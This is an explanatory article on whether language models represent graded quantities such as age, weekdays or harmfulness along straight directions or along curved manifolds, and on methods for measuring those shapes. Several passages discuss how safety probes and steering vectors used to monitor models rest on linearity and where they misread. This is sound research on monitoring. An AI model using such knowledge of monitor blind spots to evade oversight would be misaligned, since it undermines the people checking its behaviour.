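# Are Safety-Relevant Quantities Represented as Directions, Curves or Manifolds Inside Language Models?

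## What it means to store a quantity as a direction, a curve or a surface

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Each token passes through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. At each layer, the model computes a list of several thousand numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, and three specify a point in a room. An activation of four thousand numbers specifies a point in a space of four thousand dimensions, which also has distances, directions and shapes.

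Almost all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer reads a running activation called the residual stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define the residual stream at a given layer as the token's starting vector plus the output of every block up to that layer. Attention blocks bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward blocks work on one token at a time.

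Some of the properties that activations carry are graded, or come in degrees, such as a person's age, the harmfulness of a request, or the chance that an answer is right. To see how a model stores age, a researcher can run it on many sentences that differ mainly in the stated age, then average the activations for each age to get a centroid. The centroids for ages 1 to 100 trace a path, which may be straight or curved. A concept that varies in two ways, as colour does in hue and lightness, may spread out into a surface. A smooth curve or surface with few dimensions inside a much larger space is called a manifold. Most tools for monitoring or correcting a model from the inside treat these paths as straight lines.

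### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a model's activations. Researchers collect activations for texts with known labels, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fit a list of weights w so that the score w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … is high for one label and low for the other. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far an activation h lies along it. Comparing the score with a threshold classifies the text. Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

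A steering vector changes a property instead of reading it. *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes building one for truthfulness by averaging the activations of several true statements and subtracting the average for several similar false ones. The resulting vector points from the false average to the true average. Adding a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model runs should make the output more truthful, and subtracting it should make the output less truthful. Researchers call this method difference of means, or contrastive activation addition.

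A probe's direction and the steering arrow need not coincide. Suppose that two class centroids differ by 2 in the first coordinate and by 1 in the second, so the steering arrow is (2, 1). Suppose also that the coordinates are uncorrelated within each class, with variances 4 and 1. The Fisher discriminant, the classical formula for the best separating direction, then divides each difference by its variance, which gives (0.5, 1). The probe therefore relies mostly on the second coordinate, although steering moves mostly along the first. Sadeghi and Becker found this split in practice when they compared directions ranging from the difference of means to the Fisher discriminant. They tested three models, for truthfulness and for sentiment, holding the disturbance to unrelated text fixed. In all six combinations, the best steering direction differed from the best probe and lay closer to the difference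 of means.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that meanings are directions is older than today's models. The most famous example comes from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that small networks learned for single words. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) recounts that subtracting the vector for Man from the vector for King and adding the vector for Woman gives a point whose nearest word is Queen. The step from male to female therefore seems to have roughly the same direction and length for monarchs as for other people.

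Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic stated the modern claim in two parts in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The first, composition as addition, is that when several features (properties that the model represents) are present, the activation is the sum of their vectors. Informal feedback, for example, is represented as a "feedback" vector plus an "informal" vector. The second, intensity as scaling, is that the strength of a feature is the length of its vector. If a passage probably refers to Monday but is ambiguous, the "Monday" vector should be shorter.

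For graded quantities, intensity as scaling is the most important property. It implies, for example, that harmfulness has a fixed direction and that the distance along it gives the degree of harm. Olah's wording leaves open whether length represents intensity or the model's confidence that the feature is present. This matters because a mildly harmful request and a request with an even chance of being very harmful could both be stored as half-length vectors, and a monitor should distinguish them.

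Olah wrote the note partly because an earlier definition from his group had merged the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they add and scale. He considers adding and scaling the deeper property, and a feature with several dimensions can have it too. Every point on a manifold then lies on its own ray from zero, and moving outward along that ray means "more of the same". Researchers who define "linear" differently can therefore agree on all the data and still disagree on whether a representation is linear. Safety tools that use one direction per concept rely on the narrower claim that features are one-dimensional.

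Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, formalized the idea that models represent concepts as directions. They distinguished three meanings of "linear representation": that all word pairs such as king and queen differ along the same line, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. They proved that if output words that differ only in the concept differ along one direction, that direction also works as a probe on the model's internal state. They also proved that a matching direction in the space of internal states works as a steering vector, and that the two directions are the same under a suitable way of measuring angles. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, they found such directions for a variety of concepts.

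The formal treatment covers only binary concepts, such as male or female and English or French. Two centroids always lie on a straight line, however the model represents the values between or beyond them, so detecting a curve takes at least three values. Most of the evidence behind steering vectors comes from contrasting pairs, which can't determine the shape of a graded quantity's representation.

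The linear representation hypothesis has a strong form, which covers every feature, and a weak form, which covers only some. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) reports steering experiments in which both parts of Olah's formulation fail. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly but argues that safety work should not count on it.

### The circle of weekdays

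The days of the week are the best-known example of a quantity that language models don't store along a straight line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched the activations of two open models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, with sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary). They found the seven days in calendar order around one circle and the twelve months around another. A circle suits the week because Sunday is as near to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, and a straight line can't keep all neighboring days equally close. The circle is a single two-dimensional feature rather than two separate quantities plotted together, as latitude and longitude would be. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible when no rotation of its axes splits it into independent parts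 or into parts that never occur together, and the weekday circle scored high on their measures of irreducibility.

They also tested whether models use the circle to compute. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 answered only 8 correctly, although it also has the circle. They fitted a probe that maps the activation at the day's token to the point (cos 2πd/7, sin 2πd/7), where d is the day's number. They then moved that point to a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

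On such a circle, no single arrow moves every day to the next. Put Monday at (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1. The arrow from Monday to Tuesday is about (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday gives a point far outside the circle, at 1.76 times the radius and at an angle slightly back towards Wednesday. Reading the day is easier because the circle lies in a plane, so two linear probes, one for the cosine and one for the sine, recover the day. Engels and colleagues accept that their circle is linear in this sense.

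The days can lie on a circle without the arcs between them representing anything. Olah suggested that a model placing midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday would be some evidence of a continuous representation. Engels and colleagues reported something close to this, with "very early on Monday" shifted towards Sunday and "very late" towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B and found them small. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much as clock times did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by about a minute. A push of the same size along a direction outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours, so the model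 does represent the time of day, but outside that plane.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the week is represented as seven discrete states arranged in a circle. One of their results favours the view that intensity is represented by scaling. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle by 21 to 27 percent of the radius, and hardly moved around the circle. Because the week has only seven values, these results don't settle how models store quantities that vary continuously.

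### Activations as sums of points on manifolds

A more general model has room for both lines and circles. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds*, write an activation x as

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

where the sum runs over the few concepts present in the text, out of a very large number. Each mᵢ is a point on the manifold of concept i (this particular age, that particular day), and fᵢ places the manifold in activation space. If a manifold is a ray, a half-line starting at zero, its term is a number times a fixed direction. If all the manifolds are rays, the formula is the linear representation hypothesis again. Composition as addition thus survives in the general model, and the straight line becomes one possible shape for a term.

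Bhalla and colleagues plotted activations of Llama 3.1 8B for age, temperature, weekday and colour and found smooth, often curved structures, with colours on a bowl-shaped surface. They offer the formula as a setting for proofs and do not claim that real networks follow it. They call the word "manifold" partly convention and "partly hope".

### Reading, shape and steering

Arguments about linearity often run three questions together. Can a linear probe read the quantity? What shape do its values trace? Can one fixed vector, added at any starting value, change it? *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot-control models that act on camera images and written instructions, has a compact example in which the answers differ. Let the activation for a value t be

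a(t) = (t, cos t, sin t).

This is a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. A probe that uses only the first coordinate recovers t exactly, even though the curve spans three dimensions.

Now steer. At t = 0 the activation is (0, 1, 0). To raise t by π, the obvious move is to add π along the direction that the probe reads, which gives (π, 1, 0). The activation that belongs to t = π is (π, −1, 0), on the opposite side of the coil. The probe reports complete success, yet the activation is now off the manifold, at a point that no value of t produces. A difference-of-means vector does no better. The arrow from a(0) to a(π) is (π, −2, 0), and it works at t = 0 by construction. At t = π it leads to (2π, −3, 0) when the correct point is (2π, 1, 0), an error twice as wide as the coil. A fixed vector can follow a quantity everywhere only if equal steps in the quantity always produce the same displacement,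 and on the helix the displacement turns as t grows. (Whole turns are the exception: adding 2π to the first coordinate always lands back on the curve.)

The helix also illustrates two kinds of distance. From t = 0 to t = 2π, the straight-line distance is 2π, about 6.3, while the shortest path along the curve is 2π√2, about 8.9. The distance along the curve, called on-manifold or geodesic distance, is the natural measure if the model ordinarily enters only states on the curve.

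If a quantity is stored as an angle on a full circle, a single linear probe cannot recover it, because almost every score corresponds to two points. On a half circle, one probe can put all the values in the right order and still get the spacing wrong. A 30-degree step changes the score by 0.13 at the end of the arc but by 0.5 near the middle. Such a score is ordinal, like a scale of mild, moderate and severe, and AUC will not reveal the uneven steps because it depends only on order. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) make a related distinction between linear representation, where features enter the activation as a sum of directions, and linear accessibility, where a linear readout can recover them. A network could represent features linearly and still need a non-linear decoder to recover them.

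These possibilities occur in practice. In the robot-control study, activations for the angle of the robot's wrist traced an open arc whose ends lay far apart, although the wrist positions at those ends differ by only 14 degrees. Distance to a target is a single number, but the model represented it along two nearly perpendicular directions, one for the approach and one for the last 15 centimetres.

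Networks differ in how they behave when their activations leave the manifold. Goodfire trained a small toy model to predict the next image of a car driving in a valley. The activations for the car's position lay along a curved string. Steering along the string moved the car smoothly over the hill. Steering straight from one position to another passed through regions where the predicted image was garbled, and some straight paths crossed another part of the string, which made the car jump to a different place. How often language models fail in this way is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between quantities.

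### What safety tools assume

Developers already rely on such readings. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to probes for cyber-attack requests in the public versions of Gemini. Probes take little extra compute because the model computes its activations anyway. In one design, the system uses the probe's score alone when it is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to a slower language model. This works to the extent that middling scores correspond to doubtful cases, so it assumes that the spacing of the scores is meaningful as well as their order. The simplest probe in the study is a weighted sum averaged over the prompt. Several others, including the one the team selected, first pass the activation through a small non-linear network, which developers can do when they have the labelled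 data to fit one.

The assumption is more explicit for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, each computed as a difference in means for one trait. Developers can use each vector both to monitor its trait and to suppress it, so the same direction has to work for reading and steering.

A tool can also fail for reasons unrelated to curvature. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. A curved path could cause these failures, but they could also occur with a straight path if the probe had learned to detect alarming vocabulary.

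The same caution applies to steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) studied 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and found that steering was more reliable where the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. Braun concludes that steering vectors become unreliable where a straight direction approximates the behaviour poorly. The finding fits a curved representation, but it would also fit a dataset that mixes several behaviours, each with its own straight direction, and two-choice questions cannot show which explanation is correct.

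## How to find the shape of a graded quantity in a model

To find the shape, a researcher writes prompts that vary only the quantity, records activations at one layer and one token, and averages them for each value. The researcher then reduces the number of dimensions, fits a straight line and a smooth curve through the averages, and tests both on values left out of the fit. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) describes most of these steps in full and applies them to weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. Choices at every step can hide a curve or produce a false one.

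As a toy example, suppose a model's activations for the values 0 to 10 are evenly spaced along a half-circle of radius 1. The value v is at the angle πv/10, so 0 is at (1, 0), 5 is at (0, 1) and 10 is at (−1, 0).

### Prompts

The averages also reflect anything else that changes along with the quantity. In the letter task of Wurgaft and colleagues, the prompt names a starting letter and asks for the letter one or two places later. The starting letter therefore advances with the answer, and the averages would trace almost the same path if the activations encoded only the starting letter. Their weekday task avoids this problem by combining all seven starting days with all seven increments, so every answer occurs once with every starting day.

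Activations are more scattered in ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues took about 50,000 web excerpts that end in the name of a weekday. Activations for the same day scattered by 0.65 times the radius of the weekday circle, although neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. They then made seven versions of each excerpt, one per day, and subtracted the average activation of the seven from each. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, so most of it had come from the preceding words, which shift all seven days together. Matched versions are easy to write for a weekday or an age but much harder for harmfulness, because it is hard to make a request more harmful without changing the rest of its content.

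The prompt's wording also affects what the model predicts next. Day names received 74 percent of the model's next-token probability after arithmetic questions about weekdays, but only 2 percent after neutral sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train". Gupta and colleagues preferred the neutral sentences because a question whose answer must be one of seven words may itself force the activations into seven groups.

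### Layer and token

Early and middle layers tend to represent what the text is about, while late layers tend to represent the coming output. Wurgaft and colleagues used layer 28 of 32, where the model should have already computed the answer. Gupta and colleagues moved activations around the weekday circle at layers 2 and 28. The model's output changed smoothly at layer 28, but at layer 2 it changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. Someone who examined only layer 28 could easily have mistaken seven separate states for a continuum.

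The activations must come from a token that carries the quantity. In a clock time such as 19:37, the last token holds only the minutes. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, added noise to the activation at that token and found that the answers changed little, probably because the hour usually settles the question. They also found that the shape depends on the task. Their prompts listed three people with a date for each. At the last token of the prompt, the dates formed a circle when the question was who came first, and separate clusters when it was who acted in spring. A measured shape is therefore specific to the layer, token and task.

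### Averages and principal components

Averaging cancels much of the unrelated variation, but it can produce a centroid that resembles none of the activations. Suppose half the prompts for the value 5 put the model in its state for 3, and the other half put it in its state for 7. The centroid is then (0, 0.81), inside the half-circle, where no activation lies. Gupta and colleagues faced this risk with prompts that were ambiguous between two days, so they analysed the two groups of activations separately. Plotting individual activations along with the centroids shows whether a centroid lies far from the activations it averages.

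Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the few directions along which the points vary most. Wurgaft and colleagues kept 64 of 4,096 dimensions. The largest variation may not reflect the quantity of interest. For example, with prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}", Gupta and colleagues found that the first component tracked the clock time almost exclusively, while the circle of weekdays lay in the second and third.

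Keeping too few PCA components can also make a curve look straight. On the half-circle, the first component is horizontal and accounts for 81 percent of the variance of the eleven centroids. A researcher who kept only that component would see a straight line, so a high share of variance in one component is weak evidence that a quantity is represented along a straight line. Researchers can also mistake an artifact for a curved representation, because PCA plots of ordered data often show an arch for reasons unrelated to the concept (the horseshoe effect).

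### Fitting a line and a curve

A cubic spline is a chain of cubic polynomials that join smoothly. Wurgaft and colleagues use one that passes through every centroid, so it has zero error on those centroids whatever the true shape. A fair comparison with a straight line requires testing both on values that were not used to fit either.

On the toy scale, we can compare a line and a spline by fitting both to the even values and predicting the odd ones. The least-squares line, which takes equal steps for equal differences in value, misses the odd centroids by 0.21 to 0.49, with the largest error at 5. The spline misses by at most 0.02. If the scale had been straight and the centroids a little noisy, the spline would have fitted the noise, and the line would usually have predicted better.

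Leaving whole values out of the fit tests whether the curve goes to the right place between the values it was fitted to. Holding out only prompts is easier, but it shows only whether the centroids are stable, because every value still appears in the fit. A straight line with equal steps between values will fit poorly if the quantity is curved, but also if it is straight and unevenly spaced. Fitting a second straight line with free spacing helps distinguish the two cases.

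Fitting a spline also requires specifying the order of the values and whether the ends meet. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) lists this and the need for labels as limitations of the method. If a researcher wrongly closed the half-circle into a loop, the curve would gain a shortcut from 10 back to 0, and every long distance along it would be suspect. Gupta and colleagues checked their loop by confirming that the shortest round trip through the seven centroids visits the days in calendar order.

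*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) offers an alternative that needs no centroids and does not force the curve through noisy points. An ordinary linear probe fits weights that predict the value v from the activation x. Modell's Manifold Probe fits weights w and a function f together, so that w·x + b predicts f(v). It then fits a second function uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the predictions fail. A penalty on the squared second derivative of f, with its strength set from the data, favors smooth functions. Each function has a matching direction in activation space, and multiplying each direction by its function and adding the results gives the curve. A straight, evenly spaced scale would yield one function, v itself, while the half-circle would yield two, one that falls steadily and one that peaks at 5.

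Using layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, Modell fitted the probe to half of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and scored it on the other half. The probe could predict several functions of the release date besides the date itself, and together these functions roughly separated the decades. The release date therefore lies on a curve that bends through several dimensions, even though a linear probe can read the year. The method assumes that the value is independent of everything else in the text, which is doubtful here because titles from 1950 and 2020 differ in more than their dates.

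### Distance along the curve

Comparing the distance along the curve (the on-manifold distance) with the straight-line distance measures how much the curve bends. Wurgaft and colleagues compute the on-manifold distance by dividing the spline between two centroids into 150 small steps and adding up their lengths.

From 0 to 10 on the half-circle, the arc is π, or about 3.14, and the straight chord is 2, which gives a ratio of 1.57. A straight path has a ratio of 1. The ratio depends heavily on which values are compared. From 0 to 5, the arc is 1.57 and the chord 1.41, a ratio of 1.11. For neighbouring values it is only 1.004. A study that compared only neighbours would miss the curve entirely, so a ratio means little unless the range of values comes with it. (Ratios from a learned metric, which does not weight all directions equally, are not comparable with these.)

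Noise inflates the ratio of path length to end-to-end distance. Suppose eleven centroids lie on a straight line, 0.2 apart, and sampling error displaces each by 0.1 in a random direction in 64 dimensions. Random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the errors of two neighbours differ by about 0.14. Each step is then about √(0.2² + 0.14²) ≈ 0.245 long instead of 0.2. The ten steps add up to 2.45, while the end-to-end distance is still about 2, so the ratio is 1.22 even though the underlying line is straight. Using more prompts per value reduces the error, and a smoothing penalty or fewer dimensions removes some of what remains.

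Wurgaft and colleagues also compared both distances with how much the model's output probabilities differ between values, again measured along a fitted curve. On-manifold distance had a correlation with this output difference of 0.999 for letters and 0.89 for months, compared with 0.71 and 0.53 for straight-line distance. This suggests that on-manifold distance is more meaningful, but some agreement is expected because layer 28 is close to the output.

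### Scoring rival shapes

A contest between a line and a spline doesn't say which curve the quantity follows. Supervised multi-dimensional scaling, the method that Tiblias and colleagues introduced, scores a list of candidate shapes against the same activations. A candidate is a rule for how far apart any two values should be. With values rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and δ for the difference between two of them, the rules include:

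- line: δ
- half-circle: 2 sin(πδ/2)
- circle: 2 sin(π·min(δ, 1 − δ))
- clusters: 1 for any two different values

On the scale from 0 to 10, if the values lie on the line, 5 is half as far from 0 as 10 is. On the half-circle, 5 is 71 percent as far. On the circle, 0 and 10 are at the same point. Under the cluster rule, 5 and 10 are equally far from 0.

Classical multi-dimensional scaling turns the table of ideal distances into coordinates for each value. Regression then finds a matrix W that maps activations as closely as possible onto those coordinates. Finally, the method measures the remaining error, called stress, on activations that it did not use for the regression:

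S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²

Here dᵢⱼ is the ideal distance between examples i and j, and both sums run over all pairs. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher scores are better.

They applied the method to questions about time in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Calendar dates fitted a circle best. Durations, and frequencies such as "every three weeks", fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, where the step from days to weeks is about as big as the step from months to years. Events of the 20th century fitted a half-circle, and seasons fitted clusters. The best-fitting shape was mostly the same across model families and sizes. The table gives scores for five of the seven candidate shapes in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

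| Quantity | Line | Logarithmic line | Half-circle | Circle | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | 1.73 | 1.31 | 2.04 | **2.21** | 0.46 |
| Duration | 1.63 | **2.71** | 1.65 | 1.58 | 1.11 |
| 20th-century event | 1.91 | 1.85 | **2.07** | 1.67 | 0.62 |
| Season | 6.13 | 6.06 | 6.29 | 5.98 | **6.42** |
| Warm or cold month | 5.70 | 5.70 | 5.70 | 0.00 | 5.70 |

Many of the margins are small. The half-circle beats the line by only 2.07 to 1.91 for historical events, and Tiblias and colleagues needed 500 resamplings of the data to separate the leading shapes reliably. With only two values, as in the last row, every rule that keeps them apart gets the same score, and the circle fails only because it puts both at the same point.

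Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that the logarithmic result may be partly an artefact of their prompts, in which the durations were roughly logarithmically spaced. The evidence that times of day form a circle is weaker than the circle's first-place ranking suggests. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circle scored 1.21 with the true labels and 0.99 with randomly shuffled ones, whereas shuffling roughly halved the score for calendar dates.

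The cluster rule is also narrow because it requires all clusters to be equally far apart, which is possible for at most four clusters in the three dimensions that the researchers used. Seven separate states arranged in a ring would therefore score as a circle, so the circle scoring best does not show that the quantity is continuous.

A more fundamental limitation is that W can stretch some directions and discard others. A good score for the half-circle shows that linear probes can recover half-circle coordinates from the activations, and a good score for the line shows that a linear probe can recover the value. The same activations can score well on both, as they would if they formed a helix. The scores are therefore better evidence of what a linear readout can extract than of the distances in the model's own space.

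### What a sparse autoencoder does to a curve

Unlike all these methods, sparse autoencoders don't need a quantity chosen in advance or labels for it, which makes them attractive for finding quantities nobody thought to look for. Researchers usually interpret the directions in an autoencoder's dictionary one at a time. Bhalla and colleagues asked how those directions represent a curve, and they distinguished three outcomes.

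The autoencoder may capture the curve with a small group of directions. For the half-circle, one horizontal and one vertical direction are enough, provided the origin is shifted because weights can't be negative. Their weights then change smoothly along the scale from 0 to 10. The autoencoder may instead shatter the curve into local pieces. For example, five directions could each cover two units of the scale, with one active at a time. The third possible outcome is dilution, where several overlapping directions are active at every point and the group is much larger than the curve requires.

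A sparse autoencoder can lower its training loss by splitting a curve among more directions. If each of the five directions has to represent its part of the half-circle alone, the largest error is 0.31, and with ten directions it falls to 0.16. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports a similar effect on a toy circle, where covering the circle with more directions slightly reduced the autoencoders' total loss.

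To test the three outcomes against a known answer, Bhalla and colleagues built a synthetic benchmark of 48 shapes, with six variants of each of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. They placed the shapes at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space and made each data point by adding points from four of them. They then trained autoencoders with 512 dictionary directions and varied how many could be active at once, from 3 to 25. Compact capture was best when about four directions could be active. With fewer, the shapes broke up across unrelated groups of directions, and with many more, the representation became diluted. The benchmark is probably easier than a real model, because the 48 shapes need only about 126 dimensions in total, so the space has room for all of them.

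Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. Reconstructing a curve took many more directions than the number of dimensions it occupies. For calendar years, some directions were active only for years ending in a particular digit, and others tracked the decade.

To regroup the pieces, they recorded only whether each direction was active (s = 1) or inactive (s = −1), and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

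p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often direction i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly directions i and j tend to be active together, after accounting for all the others. An algorithm groups strongly coupled directions, whether the coupling is positive or negative. Positive couplings within a group suggest compact capture, negative ones suggest local pieces that replace one another, and a mixture suggests dilution. PCA then shows whether each group traces a low-dimensional shape.

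In a small test with three directions each for colours, weekdays and temperature, the couplings cleanly separated the three concepts, as did a simpler measure, the probability that one direction is active given that another is. Engels and colleagues had found the weekday circle by comparing where directions point, but that method failed in this test because pieces of one curve can point in very different ways. Without labels, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one nobody had specified, for the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call the approach a workaround, because directions that respond to several things at once make the couplings less distinct.

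A single dictionary direction can therefore be misleading when used in a safety tool. Suppose that the scale from 0 to 10 measures harmfulness and is divided into five pieces, and that a researcher finds the direction for values from 4 to 6. It is active on moderately harmful requests but inactive on both harmless requests and the most harmful ones. A researcher who tested it only on harmless and moderately harmful requests could mistake it for a harmfulness detector. The direction also fails for steering. At 5 the activation is (0, 1), and adding the direction once gives (0, 2), which is further from the centre and no closer to 6. A different training run might also divide the scale at other points. When Bhalla and colleagues compared autoencoders of different designs, the individual directions matched poorly, but their combined activity along a given curve matched well.

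## How to check that a curve is real and that the model uses it

### The horseshoe effect

The most common trap is the horseshoe effect, in which PCA produces an arch for almost any ordered scale. This requires only that the similarity between two centroids falls as the gap between their values grows.

Place the values of a scale at positions t from 0 to 1, and suppose that the centroids at s and t have the dot product c − ½|s − t|, where c is a constant. After subtracting the average activation, PCA looks for patterns f that average zero along the scale and satisfy

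∫ (c − ½|s − t|) f(t) dt = λf(s) + constant

where λ is the variance of that component. Differentiating twice with respect to s turns the left side into −f(s), because the slope of |s − t| jumps from −1 to 1 at s = t. So λf″ = −f, and f must be a wave. Differentiating only once shows that the wave is flat at both ends of the scale, since its slope there is proportional to the average of f, which is zero. The waves that fit are cos(πt), cos(2πt), cos(3πt) and so on, with variances of 1/(πk)² for k = 1, 2, 3. The first three account for 61, 15 and 7 percent of the total.

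A plot of the first two components therefore shows x = cos(πt) against y = cos(2πt), apart from a change of scale. Since cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1, the points lie on the parabola y = 2x² − 1.

If every step in a path is perpendicular to all the others, the path has exactly these similarities once the average is subtracted. The path has no overall bend in any one direction, but its PCA plot is a smooth arch. A random walk also produces this arch. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) derives the same cosines for a random walk and confirms them with 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions.

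A parabola in a PCA plot shows that neighbouring values have similar activations. It is also evidence that the activations don't lie evenly spaced along a straight line, since PCA would plot such a line as straight. It doesn't show that the model uses the bend. A later layer could use the second coordinate, which is high at both ends of the scale and low in the middle, to separate extreme values from middling ones, but the plot would look the same if no later layer used it. The components after the second help to distinguish a simple arc from a horseshoe, because the half-circle in the previous section lies in a single plane and so has no third component.

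*Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) traces the effect to Guttman's work in psychology (1968) and to Kendall's (1970), which grew out of ordering archaeological finds. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes worked out the case where similarity falls exponentially and applied it to 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives. Each party formed its own horseshoe, with members roughly in order of ideology. In their solution the waves are sin(3.67(t − ½)) and cos(6.39(t − ½)). These frequencies are close to the π and 2π above, but the curve is no longer an exact parabola, and the first coordinate turns back over the last 7 percent of the scale at each end. If harmfulness had this geometry, a monitor that read only the first component would score the most harmful requests slightly below some milder ones.

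Researchers disagree about whether to call the horseshoe an artefact. *Applications and Comparison of Dimensionality Reduction Methods for Microbiome Data* attributes it to distance measures that saturate, so that all distant samples look equally different. Morton, Toran and colleagues (2017), in *Uncovering the Horseshoe Effect in Microbial Analyses*, say that in microbiome data the horseshoe helps analysts find real niches across environments. Both can be right, because the order of the points along the horseshoe may reflect a real gradient even if its shape has no meaning. Inferring a cause from the horseshoe's shape is risky. In *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) note that in genetics, similarity between neighbouring populations creates wave patterns that confound the traces of actual migrations.

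### Where the curves come from

The horseshoe calculation takes the similarities as given. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives them from text. The theory concerns word embedding models, which learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words occur near each other. The principal components of these vectors are the main patterns in a table of co-occurrences, adjusted for how common each word is.

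Their main assumption is that, within a concept such as the months, this adjusted co-occurrence depends only on the distance between two values, so January and April should appear together about as often as March and June. If the scale wraps around, the patterns are sines and cosines that fit the loop a whole number of times, and the slowest pair forms a circle. If the scale has two ends and co-occurrence falls exponentially with distance, the patterns form an open curve much like the horseshoe, with faster and smaller waves in the later components. The exact formulas also assume evenly spaced values and vectors with enough dimensions.

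Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrences in Wikipedia fit the assumption well for months and historical years. The predicted curves matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a large language model. When they deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the table, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and a handful of such words was enough to recover the order.

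On this account, a model can acquire a curve by learning which words appear together, before it has any task that needs the curve. The same would apply to degrees of severity if words for mild problems tend to appear near each other and away from words for serious ones. The proofs don't cover transformers, whose activations depend on context. For example, Karkada and colleagues found that the circle of months became rounder from layer to layer when a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month.

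*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) starts from distances between the values of a concept and makes two assumptions about activations scaled to length 1. First, each value has its own point, which moves continuously as the value changes. Second, for nearby values a distance d apart, the cosine similarity of their points is a smooth, decreasing function g of d². The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so these points are about √(−2g′(0))·d apart. Adding up small steps shows that length along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept, however much the curve bends.

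The prediction is testable, but the result depends on choosing the right distance for the concept. In GPT-2, the 20th-century years lay along a curve in nearly perfect order (rank correlation above 0.99), but equal numbers of years did not cover equal lengths of the curve. Modell and colleagues then tried a logarithmic scale counted back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, and the correlation between distance on that scale and distance along the curve reached 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Because they chose the scale after the uniform one had failed, the good fit is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it in advance. For calendar dates in a text-embedding model, a plain circular scale gave a correlation of 0.97, but only after they had reduced the data to a few components.

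Modell and colleagues also suggest why bending might be useful. A gentle arc is enough if later layers only read the value z. If the curve extends into further dimensions that hold z², z³ and so on, a linear readout can compute many more functions of z, such as whether z is close to some middle value.

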